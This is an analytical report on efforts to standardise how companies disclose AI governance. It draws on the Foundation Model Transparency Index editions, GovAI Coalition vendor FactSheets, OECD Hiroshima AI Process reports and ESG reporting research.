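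The researchers tried this on two companies' public documents from 2023, focusing on risk measurement. OpenAI's 1,200-word account of its approach to safety rated low on coverage because it addressed only performance and privacy of the listed risk areas. Duolingo, which uses AI to write and mark an English test, rated high for an 18-page set of standards that omitted only environmental effects and third-party issues such as copyright. These ratings do not show that Duolingo managed AI risk better than OpenAI, since choosing a different document could have changed the score. Dotan and colleagues note that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published later that year, was far more detailed. A standard that specified where companies should report would have removed the choice of document.

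The model would do less to reduce disagreement between raters. Its creators expect evaluators to differ widely in what they accept as evidence, and consider some subjectivity desirable. A startup also told them it worried about losing marks because it hadn't written its AI ethics processes into formal policies. Any standard based mainly on documents will have the same bias against small companies.

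ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside body can certify that a company meets it. Partnership on AI mentions it and NIST's framework as examples of what a company might use to assess the risks of individual systems. A standard report could state whether the company has a certificate, but it would also need to state what the certificate covers, because a certificate for one product team is weak evidence about the rest of the company.

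### Is it too early?

One serious objection is that AI governance is too new to standardise. Partnership on AI concedes that metrics for AI are at an early stage and that many of AI's effects are hard to quantify. Crowell & Moring reported that SEC commissioner Hester Peirce questioned whether disclosure rules should "force conformity" when industries adopt AI in different ways. A standard written in 2023 might have required detailed reporting on chatbots and left out AI agents. Companies would then have spent time on questions that mattered less each year and had little reason to report on anything newer.

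The usual response is to start with a few questions and revise them. The SEC's advisory committee called its proposal "initial scaffolding", and it has only three parts: companies would define what they mean by AI, disclose how their board oversees AI, if it does, and report AI's material effects on their operations and customers. They would have up to a year to prepare. The committee was willing to let each company choose its own definition of AI. That avoids a long argument over the definition but makes companies harder to compare, because a bank might count every credit-scoring model while a retailer counts only its chatbot.

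Revision can also be slow. GRI has promised to revise all its standards periodically, and in January 2026 it identified the effects of AI and other digital technology as a gap that needs a new standard. Work on that standard can't begin until it is fully funded. GRI started revising its labour standards, which date from 2016, in the third quarter of 2022 and expected to approve the last of them at the end of 2026. By comparison, Anthropic published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in less than three years.

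An evaluator can't follow a company over time if the report's questions keep changing, so it would make sense to divide the report by how quickly each subject changes. Questions about who approves an AI system, who checks it and how staff can report a problem would have been relevant ten years ago and probably still will be in ten years' time, so their wording can stay fixed. Questions about particular tests and safeguards could go in an annex that experts update every year, without reopening the rest of the standard.

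## What happens when companies answer a fixed list of specific questions?

The best evidence on fixed questions comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere have published three times since 2023. Each edition applies 100 yes-or-no indicators to companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on. The indicators cover what went into a model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and what happens to it after release. Only a few concern governance, and none of the findings are about companies that only use AI. Still, the Index is the closest thing AI has had to a trial of standardised reporting, because the researchers first searched for the answers themselves and then asked the companies to write them.

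### 2023: searching from outside

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) examined what ten companies had published about their flagship models by 15 September 2023. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator. A company got a point only if its documents stated the answer explicitly or pointed to it, and vague statements got nothing. An explicit "no", such as a statement that users had no way to give feedback, usually earned the point, but companies very rarely made such statements.

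The average score was 37 out of 100 and the highest was 54. For 82 of the indicators, at least one company had published an answer, so the others could presumably have done so too. The researchers showed the companies their scores before publication. *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, an article by the Index's creators, reports that all ten replied and eight contested their scores.

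*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert et al., 2023) argued that the Index's researchers had missed published facts. For example, they gave BLOOMZ, an open model from a research collaboration led by Hugging Face, no point for disclosing who owned the computers that trained it. The project's paper included this information, and the model's documentation linked to that paper near the top. Lambert et al. rescored BLOOMZ at 87%, compared with 53% in the Index.

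Lambert and his co-authors had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had, so they weren't neutral. They also thought that more than ten of the indicators made no sense for a free research model, which probably explains much of the gap. But if two researchers with a written search procedure can overlook a linked paper, an investor who spends an afternoon searching will overlook more.

### 2024: asking the companies

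*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the 100 indicators and the standard for earning a point, but asked the companies to write the answers. The researchers hoped to get more complete and clearer information without having to search for it themselves. Of the 19 developers they contacted, 14 submitted reports. The researchers scored these, discussed them with the companies over several weeks and published the final versions. The average score rose to 58.

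On average, each company disclosed information on 16.6 indicators that had not been public before, and this new information accounted for 14.2 points of the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44, still seven points higher than in 2023. Newer documents, a different set of companies and answers that the first search missed could all have contributed to that increase.

Three companies reported on the same model that the researchers had scored in 2023, which makes for a fairer comparison.

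| Company | Model | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 54 | 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 48 | 49 |

AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process, and new information earned it roughly half of its points. OpenAI's only change was to explain that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool wasn't accurate enough. The same list seems to have helped a company that was willing to answer but hadn't got round to it, and to have had almost no effect on one that had already decided what to publish.

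Much of the new information was simple. Three developers, including Microsoft and Mistral, stated that they had used no outside workers to produce or label training data, which explains much of the rise in data labour scores from 17% to 50%. Few companies would think to publish such a statement unless asked, but without it a reader can't tell whether a company used no outside workers or prefers not to discuss them.

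Company-written reports also have weaknesses. Each company chose which model to report on, so it could have picked the one it was most open about. The researchers also gave a zero whenever a company didn't claim a point, although in 2023 they had found answers in documents that the companies thought insufficient. Even when asked directly, no company earned a point for disclosing how many people its model affected, which industries used it or how use varied between countries. Some developers said they lacked this kind of information because only the businesses deploying their models collect it.

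### Did companies become less open in 2025?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average score of 41, a drop of 17 points. Members of the team announced the results in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which mentions that the criteria had changed but treats the drop as a real decline.

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were reworked versions of old ones. Some became harder to meet. A company could once earn a point with a broad description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised the model for.

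The researchers also scored a different set of companies. The table uses the published scores to show how much this matters.

| Companies included | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| All those scored that year (14, then 13) | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56 | 54 |

Among the nine companies scored both times, the drop is only six points. Most of the remaining drop comes from high scorers leaving and from four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged less than 22. The average hardly changed among companies that wrote their own reports both times, even though IBM gained 31 points and Meta lost 29.

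Individual answers give the clearest evidence that some companies became less open. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it didn't name a provider. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data and energy it had used to train its model. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. These cases show a decline but not its size across the industry, which nine unchanged indicators are too few to measure. For scores to show a trend, a revised questionnaire would need to keep a much larger core of questions fixed.

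### Fewer companies take part

Only seven of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted in 2025 submitted reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). That is 30%, down from 74% the year before. All seven had also taken part in 2024.

One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third thought this type of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell mainly to other businesses. That argument is strange because the three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), all sell mainly to businesses. In 2024, some developers told the researchers they were taking part because their customers wanted to know how transparent their products were.

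The researchers wrote reports for six companies that hadn't submitted one: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The other ten that hadn't submitted a report got no score. Microsoft declined and doesn't appear in the ranking, while xAI, which also submitted nothing, shares last place with 14 points. A company that expects to do badly may therefore prefer not to submit a report and hope that the researchers consider it too unimportant to score. The researchers could remove this incentive by scoring every company, but they would then have to search the internet for answers again, which company reports were supposed to make unnecessary.

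### An AI agent joins the search

For the six companies without reports of their own, the researchers searched by hand, as in 2023. Separately, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched the companies' official pages. It could make up to ten queries per indicator and had a tool for reading PDFs in full. The researchers compared the findings for every indicator and recorded whether the people or the agent had found more. The table gives the average number of indicators per company.

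| Subject | People found something the agent missed | Agent found something people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Data, computing power and other inputs | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| The model itself | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Use and policies after release | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| **All 100 indicators** | **8** | **13** |

Overall, the agent found more than the people did for five of the six companies and tied with them on Alibaba. Its results were poor on data and computing power, where the answer is usually deep inside one or two long documents. Somebody has to read the whole model card and understand, for example, that a sentence about one stage of training also answers a question about another. The agent did far better on use after release, where a company's policies on misuse, data deletion and reporting security flaws tend to be on many separate, short web pages that are easy to understand once found. An agent can run hundreds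 of searches for these pages without getting tired as a person would.

People missed information on 13 indicators in 2025. The team had no agent to catch such gaps in the first edition, in 2023, so if its search was about as thorough then, it would have missed information on about one indicator in eight. Not all of the missed information would have changed a score, but gaps on that scale support Lambert's complaint.

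People's mistakes were mostly oversights. The agent also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, much as the language model did when it sorted British annual reports. An expert had to check the agent's findings, and the researchers didn't report how many were false, so it is hard to estimate how much time an evaluator would save. The researchers see agents as an aid to human evaluators and didn't base any of the published scores on the agent's scores. Claude 4 dates from the first half of 2025, and a current model would probably miss less in long documents.

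It makes sense for an evaluator with limited time to read the model card and the safety framework themselves and have an AI agent read everything else.

### Scoring, and what a company's reply adds

Scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators required 1,300 scores. Two researchers independently scored each one and agreed on 89.4%, up from about 85% in the earlier editions. They resolved the 138 disagreements through discussion.

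This level of agreement is good for judgements about prose. Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed on almost a quarter of their yes-or-no answers about the White House commitments, compared with a tenth here. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both studies, so the difference probably comes more from the vague wording of those commitments than from the people involved. Each indicator in the Index has a definition, notes on what earns the point and, since 2025, an example of a good answer. Scorers also agree more easily when a company has published nothing on a subject, which was common in 2025.

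Two scorers can agree and both be wrong about a company, so the companies' replies are a useful check. Wan and colleagues sent draft scores to all 13 companies, including those that had submitted no report. On average, companies corrected, clarified or added to the information on 18.9 indicators, and final scores were 9.7 points higher than the drafts. The average draft score must have been about 31, so almost a quarter of the final average was added after the companies had seen their draft scores. AI21 Labs gained 19 points even though it had written its own report.

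So a score that nobody has checked with the company is likely to be too low, but probably by less than ten points. Some replies would have corrected errors in the draft by clearing up a misunderstanding or pointing to a page the researchers had overlooked. Others contained new information, so the draft had been right at the time. The researchers didn't report how many points came from each kind of reply. Companies also have no reason to mention a point they received by mistake, so this kind of review corrects only the errors that lowered their scores.

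It also makes the final scores less comparable. Of the six companies without their own reports, only Anthropic and DeepSeek took part in the review. Mistral scored 18 and xAI 14 without replying, while OpenAI scored 35 after replying. OpenAI may well be more open than either, but the gap of 17 to 21 points probably exaggerates the difference.

### Does reporting make companies more open?

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, and the six others averaged 25. Writing a report may lead a company to disclose things no outsider could have found. Companies that are more open may also be more likely to agree to write one.

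There is good evidence that the reports themselves matter. Companies made new information public in 2024, and AI21 Labs' 50-point gain with an unchanged model would be hard to explain otherwise. The 2025 results also fit. On 59% of the indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, only companies with their own reports scored, compared with 17% of those about the model and 22% of those about use after release. Companies publish least about inputs, so a report can add the most there.

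Security is another example. Wang and colleagues found that most of the companies they studied published nothing about how they protect their model weights from theft. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index described their measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to new disclosures that the Index prompted. Even Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, answered this question. The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the two studies covered different companies, but asking a narrow question apparently made answering easier.

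To test the other explanation, the researchers looked at six indicators on which a report couldn't raise a company's score, because the point is earned only by releasing something anyone can see, such as the model's weights, its terms of use or a log of changes. The companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six (77%) and the others 3.5 (58%), a gap of roughly 18 percentage points. If the gap were the same across all 100 indicators, existing openness would account for 18 of the 29 points between the two groups, and reporting for the remaining 11. This estimate is very rough, since it rests on six unusual indicators and 13 companies, but it suggests that the raw difference overstates the effect of reporting.

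Individual companies' scores support the same conclusion. Without IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the average for companies with reports falls from 54 to 36.5. OpenAI wrote a report and still got at most three of the 34 points for inputs. Anthropic didn't write one, though it discussed its draft scores with the researchers at length. It scored 46, ahead of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. (Wan and colleagues also give its score as 43 in one place, but only 46 fits the published average.)

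A fixed list probably produces a lot of new information only from companies that are willing to share it, but it also gets some unwilling companies to refuse openly. Amazon acknowledged on 33 indicators that it doesn't publish the information, and Google did so on 30. Anthropic's report uses the same sentence about proprietary information for 27. Google sometimes gave specific reasons, such as that figures on computing power could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Outsiders can dispute a reason like that. They might point out that IBM disclosed both its computing power and the cost of its model, about $10 million, though Google could reply that IBM's model is much smaller and there is less to copy.

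### What a high score means

IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest score in the Index's history, and the company answered six questions that nobody else did. Almost all its answers copy the format of the examples the researchers had supplied. This is what standardised reporting should look like, since a reader can find the same fact in the same form each time. It is also what a company would do if it mainly wanted a high score. (Stanford's AI institute has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers say didn't affect the results.)

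Lambert warned in 2023 that the Index would become "a mostly pay-to-win game", in which large companies hire people to write documents that satisfy the checklist. The 2025 results only partly support this prediction. IBM, which can easily afford such staff, came first, but the start-ups Writer and AI21 Labs came second and third, far ahead of Google, Meta and Amazon, which can also afford them. His more basic objection, that a company can earn points for documentation whatever it actually does, is harder to answer. Bommasani and colleagues had acknowledged this risk themselves, and in 2024 they also admitted that they had scored generously, usually rounding half-points up.

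The score is also a poor guide to AI governance. The 2025 edition has only three indicators under accountability. They cover whether an internal or external body reviews core issues before a model's release, whether the company discloses a policy to protect whistleblowers, and what it has committed to governments. A few other indicators are related. Two examples are how the company organises the staff who build the model, which only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed, and what level of risk it would consider unacceptable, which seven companies disclosed. None of these indicators covers internal audit or what the board learns about risk. The indicator on review before release, as worded, doesn't cover whether the reviewers can stop the release. The 2023 list came a little closer, with an indicator on the company's procedure for deciding whether to release a model.

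The indicators also do not measure how good any of these arrangements are. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about their models after release, includes the same caution about its own scorecard. In the 2025 Index, eight of the 13 companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published any results on how well those safeguards worked.

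## Why do some standard forms come back too vague to use?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index defines what an answer must contain before a company earns a point for it. Two other standard forms leave much more of this up to respondents. American cities and counties use the AI FactSheet to question companies that want to sell them AI, and organisations around the world answer the questionnaire of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. Respondents fill in nearly all of both forms, but readers often can't compare the answers or base a decision on them.

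### Twenty-three questions for vendors

A city that wants software to check building permits usually buys it, and may know very little about how the vendor trained or tested it. In 2023 a group of American state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, partly to deal with this problem. (It is not connected to GovAI, the research organisation that analysed Anthropic's policy.) The coalition's FactSheet asks 23 open-ended questions about a system, and vendors can write as much or as little as they like. Vendors have to submit a completed sheet to be listed in the coalition's public registry, where cities can look for products.

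In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined the 39 sheets vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored each sheet from 1 to 3 for how much it disclosed, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology. The table shows the results on two subjects, with an example of each score.

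| Score | Training data | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (little or nothing) | 22 sheets. Data "collected with proprietary methods" | 21 sheets. "High accuracy" in the vendor's own tests, with no figure |
| 2 (partial) | 10 sheets. A chatbot for residents, trained on web pages its government customers had published | 18 sheets. A chatbot with 79.5% precision, with no account of how the vendor tested it |
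| 3 (specific) | 7 sheets. A writing assistant, trained on a random sample of text from free accounts with personal details removed | None |

(The paper also gives 22 as the number of sheets with the lowest score on performance.) Vendors did best at explaining what their systems were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Most got the lowest score on governance. When the coalition asked about their responsible AI strategy, many left the field blank, gave a broken link or replied that their governance processes were still "in progress".

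The question on performance is open-ended but quite specific. It includes the words "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?" Yet of the 21 vendors that reported no results, 18 mentioned some kind of measure without giving a number. The coalition reviews the sheets mainly for completeness, so a sentence about high accuracy is enough to count as an answer.

Even the sheets with numbers are hard to use for comparing products. One vendor in the sample reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Another reported 79.5%, explained that it counted an answer only if it was correct and addressed what the user had asked, and said its target was 90%. The second vendor disclosed more and may have used a harder test, but a city that looked only at the figures would choose the first vendor's product. None of the vendors reported results on a publicly available dataset,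 which would have made such comparisons easier.

Kuehnert and colleagues often found promotional language in vendors' answers, though they didn't count how many answers read like advertising. One vendor promised to "revolutionize government operations", and another offered "tireless" support. Some answered the question about performance with benefits to the customer, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time. A manager would want to know that, but also how often the reports contain mistakes.

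### Selling and vetting on the same page

Many of the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed treated the FactSheet as a way to find customers. One vendor, a one-person company, wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it, which makes sense when the registry works as a catalogue. Some buyers were happy with this. A finance specialist at a small city cared only about how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. Other public employees wanted to use the sheets to vet systems, and asked what data a vendor had used and whether the system would keep learning from the city's own data.

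A city vetting a chatbot wants to know when it gives wrong answers, but a vendor trying to sell it has little reason to put that in a catalogue entry that competitors can also read. One vendor complained that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that anyone can use freedom of information law to request what a company writes to a public body.

Commercial secrecy explains some gaps better than others. A company can reasonably withhold how it writes its prompts or adjusts its model, which one interviewee called "our edge". But an accuracy figure would do little to help competitors copy the product. Vendors that left it out may not have run a proper test, or may have been unhappy with the result.

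Vendors often can't answer the question on training data because many of them build on a model such as GPT-4, whose developer hasn't told them what data it was trained on. Several interviewees suggested letting vendors choose from a list of common models instead. Vendors could answer that easily, and a city could then look up what the developer has published.

### Is a vague answer a good start to a conversation?

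Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works poorly as a tool for assessing AI systems but can work well for starting a dialogue. One vendor, asked when its system performs badly, said that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". A city can respond by describing its own use and asking again. Another vendor wrote that it dealt with bias through "a mandatory human review process", so the city can ask who does the review and what they check. A privacy specialist described a vendor that had answered imperfectly but openly because it knew the city wasn't trying to catch it out.

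The researchers therefore advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on FactSheets alone. They suggest that cities combine the sheets with independent audits, trial runs and their own tests, and share their experience of vendors with each other.

This advice makes sense for a city with a contract to award, because the vendor has a good reason to reply. An index maker or a journalist can't count on a second answer. The evidence that dialogue improves disclosure is also limited. It comes from interviews with people who were already enthusiastic about the coalition, and the researchers had worked with its leaders and volunteered in it. They didn't measure whether cities that asked follow-up questions got better information. Small local governments may also lack the expertise to decide what to ask next.

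### What earlier forms had already shown

Researchers had been designing forms like this for years. The coalition drew on IBM's AI factsheets, published in 2019, and on model cards, which researchers proposed the same year. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed forms and other documentation frameworks, along with 22 studies of what happened when people used them. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with evidence from actual use. For most of the others, somebody had filled in an example to show that it was possible, which is little evidence of how a busy engineer would fill in the form or whether anyone would read the result.

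The studies gave several reasons to expect vague answers. Engineers get little credit for documentation, so under time pressure they skip questions or copy text from documents about other systems. One study found that fewer than 30% of public model cards contained evaluation results. In another, many non-technical staff couldn't correctly identify a model's purpose after reading its documentation, and one participant expected to "lose patience after 30-40 seconds" of searching.

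Winecoff and Bogen also found that many people skim a document and then arrange a meeting with whoever wrote it. That fits Kuehnert and colleagues' view of the FactSheet, but most of these readers worked for the same organisation as the writer. As they point out, asking the writer is usually difficult or impossible when another company has built the model.

They saw good arguments for and against standardising. A standard format helps readers compare systems and shows writers how much detail readers expect. But the important details vary with the type of system. It matters which kind of hospital patient records came from, because hospitals treat different patients, while the origin of computer code usually matters less. One solution they describe is a template with a fixed structure and some sections that change with the type of system.

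### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The Hiroshima AI Process began at a G7 summit in 2023 and led to a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire for organisations to report how they apply the code. Its 39 questions, in seven sections, covered subjects from risk testing and information security to investment in safety research.

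Twenty-four organisations had reported by late November 2025, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Nine were Japanese and seven American. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but also three organisations with fewer than ten employees and a preparatory school in South Korea.

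Each organisation chose what its report would cover. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on a model. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six as deployers (organisations that put AI to use). The others mixed the two or took another approach. The OECD set no page limit, and an appendix by Bogen and colleagues lists report lengths of 10 pages for Anthropic, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft.

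The reports were mostly general and hard to check. Organisations described their tests but rarely gave results, and most didn't separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. Bogen and colleagues attribute this partly to questions of the form "Does your organization do X?" In the first version of the questionnaire, for instance, the OECD asked whether an organisation disclosed privacy policies on personal data and users' prompts. A company can truthfully say yes and provide a link. Most answers on privacy were like this and included little about how companies removed personal details from training data or stopped a model from repeating them.

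### One question, two answers

The opening question was how the organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk, and two similar companies could answer it quite differently. Anthropic's answer, in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (15 April 2025), begins with "Please see" and refers the reader elsewhere. OpenAI's answer, in a report with the same title and date, starts by summarising how its Preparedness Framework classifies risks and when it requires safeguards.

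OpenAI's answer is more convenient for someone comparing companies, because they can start from the report itself. Anthropic's links may lead a patient reader to more detail, but a company can change a linked page, and Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times since April 2025. OpenAI's summary has a milder version of this problem, because the company released a new Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and a reader has to check which version the summary describes.

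About a third of all the reports relied heavily on links, and some organisations gave links instead of answers. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the form, even if they only copy text from an existing document. This would take little work and give the OECD a dated record of what each company said.

Some of the large AI developers gave less detail than smaller organisations, even though they have plenty of staff to write detailed answers. Large companies already have policies and system cards to point to, and more people check their answers for mistakes. A small firm has fewer existing documents and may welcome the attention. Some small firms gave detailed, audit-style answers, while others mixed useful information with promotion.

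### Who found the reports useful?

The clearest benefits went to the organisations that wrote the reports. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which analysed the first 20 reports, several participants found that preparing theirs clarified responsibilities and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. Reporting may therefore help a company govern its AI better, even if its published answers remain vague.

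Outside readers got less from the reports. The OECD acknowledged in its analysis that comparability was "sometimes limited". Bogen and colleagues were more critical, warning that a company with strong practices may struggle to stand out if answers are not comparable. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also reported wide variation and attributed part of it to the unstructured form. Few people may have been reading the reports. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people in the field, recruited through channels such as LinkedIn and mailing lists. About half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

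Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports and donate to Brookings, which states that the donations didn't influence the findings. One of the review's ten authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it came out. These ties would be more worrying if the review had been more favourable to large companies. The evidence in this area also comes from a small group of people and organisations. Bogen co-wrote both this review and the earlier one with Winecoff while at the Center for Democracy & Technology, which also published the rubric for scoring the FactSheets.

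### Tick-boxes and text

The OECD released a new version of the questionnaire in May 2026. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a description, so that readers can see how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. The OECD (2026) also separated model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions that fit its role.

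The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* describes early results from the new form. Between June and September 2026, 31 organisations reported, of which 26 build or use AI agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments that went beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. One of the eight was a firm with fewer than ten employees.

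With these figures, an evaluator could ask the other 18 organisations why they described no such assessment, or compare the eight descriptions. The figures don't show how common these practices are among companies, because every organisation volunteered, and an organisation can tick a box for a practice it barely follows.

### What would make the answers usable?

The FactSheet results suggest that free text works well when respondents want to explain something. Vendors described the purpose of their products well but were much worse at volunteering facts that might put buyers off. A form needs narrower questions to get those facts. A coalition of cities could ask whether the vendor has tested the system's accuracy and, if so, on what data, when, by whom and with what result. A vendor could still lie or choose an easy test, but it would find it harder to write about accuracy while hiding that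 it had never measured it.

Forms also work better when the people answering know who will read them. The vendors had to address buyers, technical reviewers and competitors in the same boxes. Organisations in the Hiroshima process had a similar problem. OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* summarises interviews with 11 of the first 19, which identified five main audiences, including international bodies and policymakers. Bogen and colleagues suggest a plain summary for general readers and technical annexes for experts. The coalition could likewise keep the sales description and put the vetting questions in a separate part. This would be more work for respondents, and Winecoff and Bogen warn that people with too little time for several documents may write all of them badly.

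Vendors could answer more frankly if their answers were confidential. A city could then learn about a system's weaknesses without revealing them to the vendor's competitors, if freedom of information law let it keep them private. Some of the 39 FactSheets were public and others had restricted access, but Kuehnert and colleagues don't report whether the restricted ones contained more. Confidentiality would also leave everyone except buyers with less information. A reasonable division would be to publish the facts that many people need, such as whether a test took place and its result, and to share details of methods and security only with buyers who agree to keep them confidential.

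A standard form also needs someone to send back inadequate answers. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to answer every question. OECD staff check that they have done so and that their links work, but don't assess the substance of the answers. The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list for giving inaccurate information or acting against what it reported, but without checking the substance, it would probably depend on someone else to discover either problem.

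Anyone can see when an answer about performance has no number in it, even though checking whether an answer is true takes access and expertise. A junior employee could return a sheet with no number and ask for a figure or the words "not tested". At five minutes a sheet, checking all 39 FactSheets would take just over three hours. This check would probably have improved the sheets more than rewriting the question, which had already asked for the level of performance.

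### The case for leaving room

Flexible forms let very different organisations take part. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, marked several sections of the Hiroshima questionnaire as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. A consultancy used its report to describe how it advises clients. A form with only fixed answers might have kept both out or led them to give misleading replies. Bogen and colleagues also found that questions about training data made little sense to software companies whose customers supply the data.

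Participants in the Hiroshima process strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. For example, the vendor with 79.5% precision would rank badly against companies that had defined accuracy more generously or given no figure. But companies with poor practices also have reason to oppose comparisons, because they would rank badly too. If all vendors had to use the same definition and test, a ranking would be less likely to penalise the honest one.

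Flexible forms don't always attract more respondents, either. Some people told Bogen and colleagues that an open form discouraged companies because deciding what to include and how to present it took so long. This is hardest on small firms, which don't have policy staff. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the questionnaire submitted a report. By comparison, most of the companies asked in 2024 answered the Transparency Index's much narrower questions, though far fewer did a year later.

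A form could ask everyone a few fixed questions, add others for each role, and leave space for explanation. It could also accept "we don't know" and "this doesn't apply to us" if the respondent gave a reason. The new Hiroshima questionnaire partly does this, and the OECD (2026) expects the simpler format to help small and medium-sized firms in particular. The OECD received 31 reports in about four months, compared with 25 in all of 2025. It had also opened the process to a wider range of organisations and asked them to pledge in advance, so the increase can't all be due to the format. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report, and the OECD has since given those that haven't reported until 15 January 2027 to be included in its next analysis.

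## What has standard reporting changed for sustainability information?

The Hiroshima questionnaire is less than two years old, too new to show what standard reporting does over time. Companies have published sustainability reports to common guidelines for more than two decades, and researchers have measured the effects across thousands of companies. Nearly all the companies studied were ordinary listed ones, so the findings apply more directly to companies that use AI than to frontier developers.

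### From voluntary guidelines to European law

GRI published its first guidelines, which were voluntary, in 2000. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), an American body that began work in 2011, wrote separate standards for 77 industries and limited them to what matters to investors. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an international group set up at the G20's request, recommended that companies report under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The ISSB took over SASB's standards in 2022 and used the TCFD's headings in its first two standards in 2023. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) have almost the same structure. Partnership on AI adopted the four-heading structure for its AI draft because investors had found it useful for subjects that are hard to measure.

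Governments then began to require reporting. According to VoxChina's *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure*, the EU introduced reporting rules in 2014 and replaced them with broader ones in 2022, while China and Singapore planned to require reports based on the ISSB standards by 2026 and 2027. In the United States, the SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024 but stopped defending it in court the following year.

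The EU has since cut back its rules. They used to cover listed companies and any large company that met two of three tests: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in assets (Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*). Now a company has to report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. A retailer with 600 employees and a turnover of €200 million would have been covered before and no longer is. The change, in force since 18 March 2026, also removed sector-specific standards and gave companies wider rights to withhold information, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. In July the European Commission adopted simplified ESRS and a voluntary standard for smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *Revised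 sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses* (2026). XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law* reports that the simplified standards are now law.

### Did compulsory reporting produce better information?

Krueger, Sautner and colleagues (2026) studied 17,680 listed companies in 65 countries between 2002 and 2020 in *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World*. They identified 38 countries that had begun to require ESG reporting, and compared how easily investors could trade companies' shares with and without such a requirement. One measure was the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell a share. Traders tend to demand a wider gap when they fear the other side knows more than they do.

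Bid-ask spreads narrowed by 8.4% after a country required reporting on all three ESG subjects. That is about half the roughly 17% improvement other researchers found after EU countries adopted international accounting standards. Trading had already begun to improve before some of the mandates, partly because several countries had first encouraged voluntary reporting. Tests showed that scandals and growing public interest in ESG explained very little of the result.

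The improvement was almost three times as large when a government institution issued the mandate as when a stock exchange did, although only eight of the 38 countries left it to an exchange. It was also about 50% larger where companies had to comply than where they could explain why they hadn't. Social pressure seemed to strengthen the effect, but there was weaker evidence that strong legal institutions did. Krueger and colleagues think this weaker evidence may reflect authorities' lack of experience in auditing and enforcing ESG reports. Authorities that had to enforce AI governance reports would probably lack that experience at first too.

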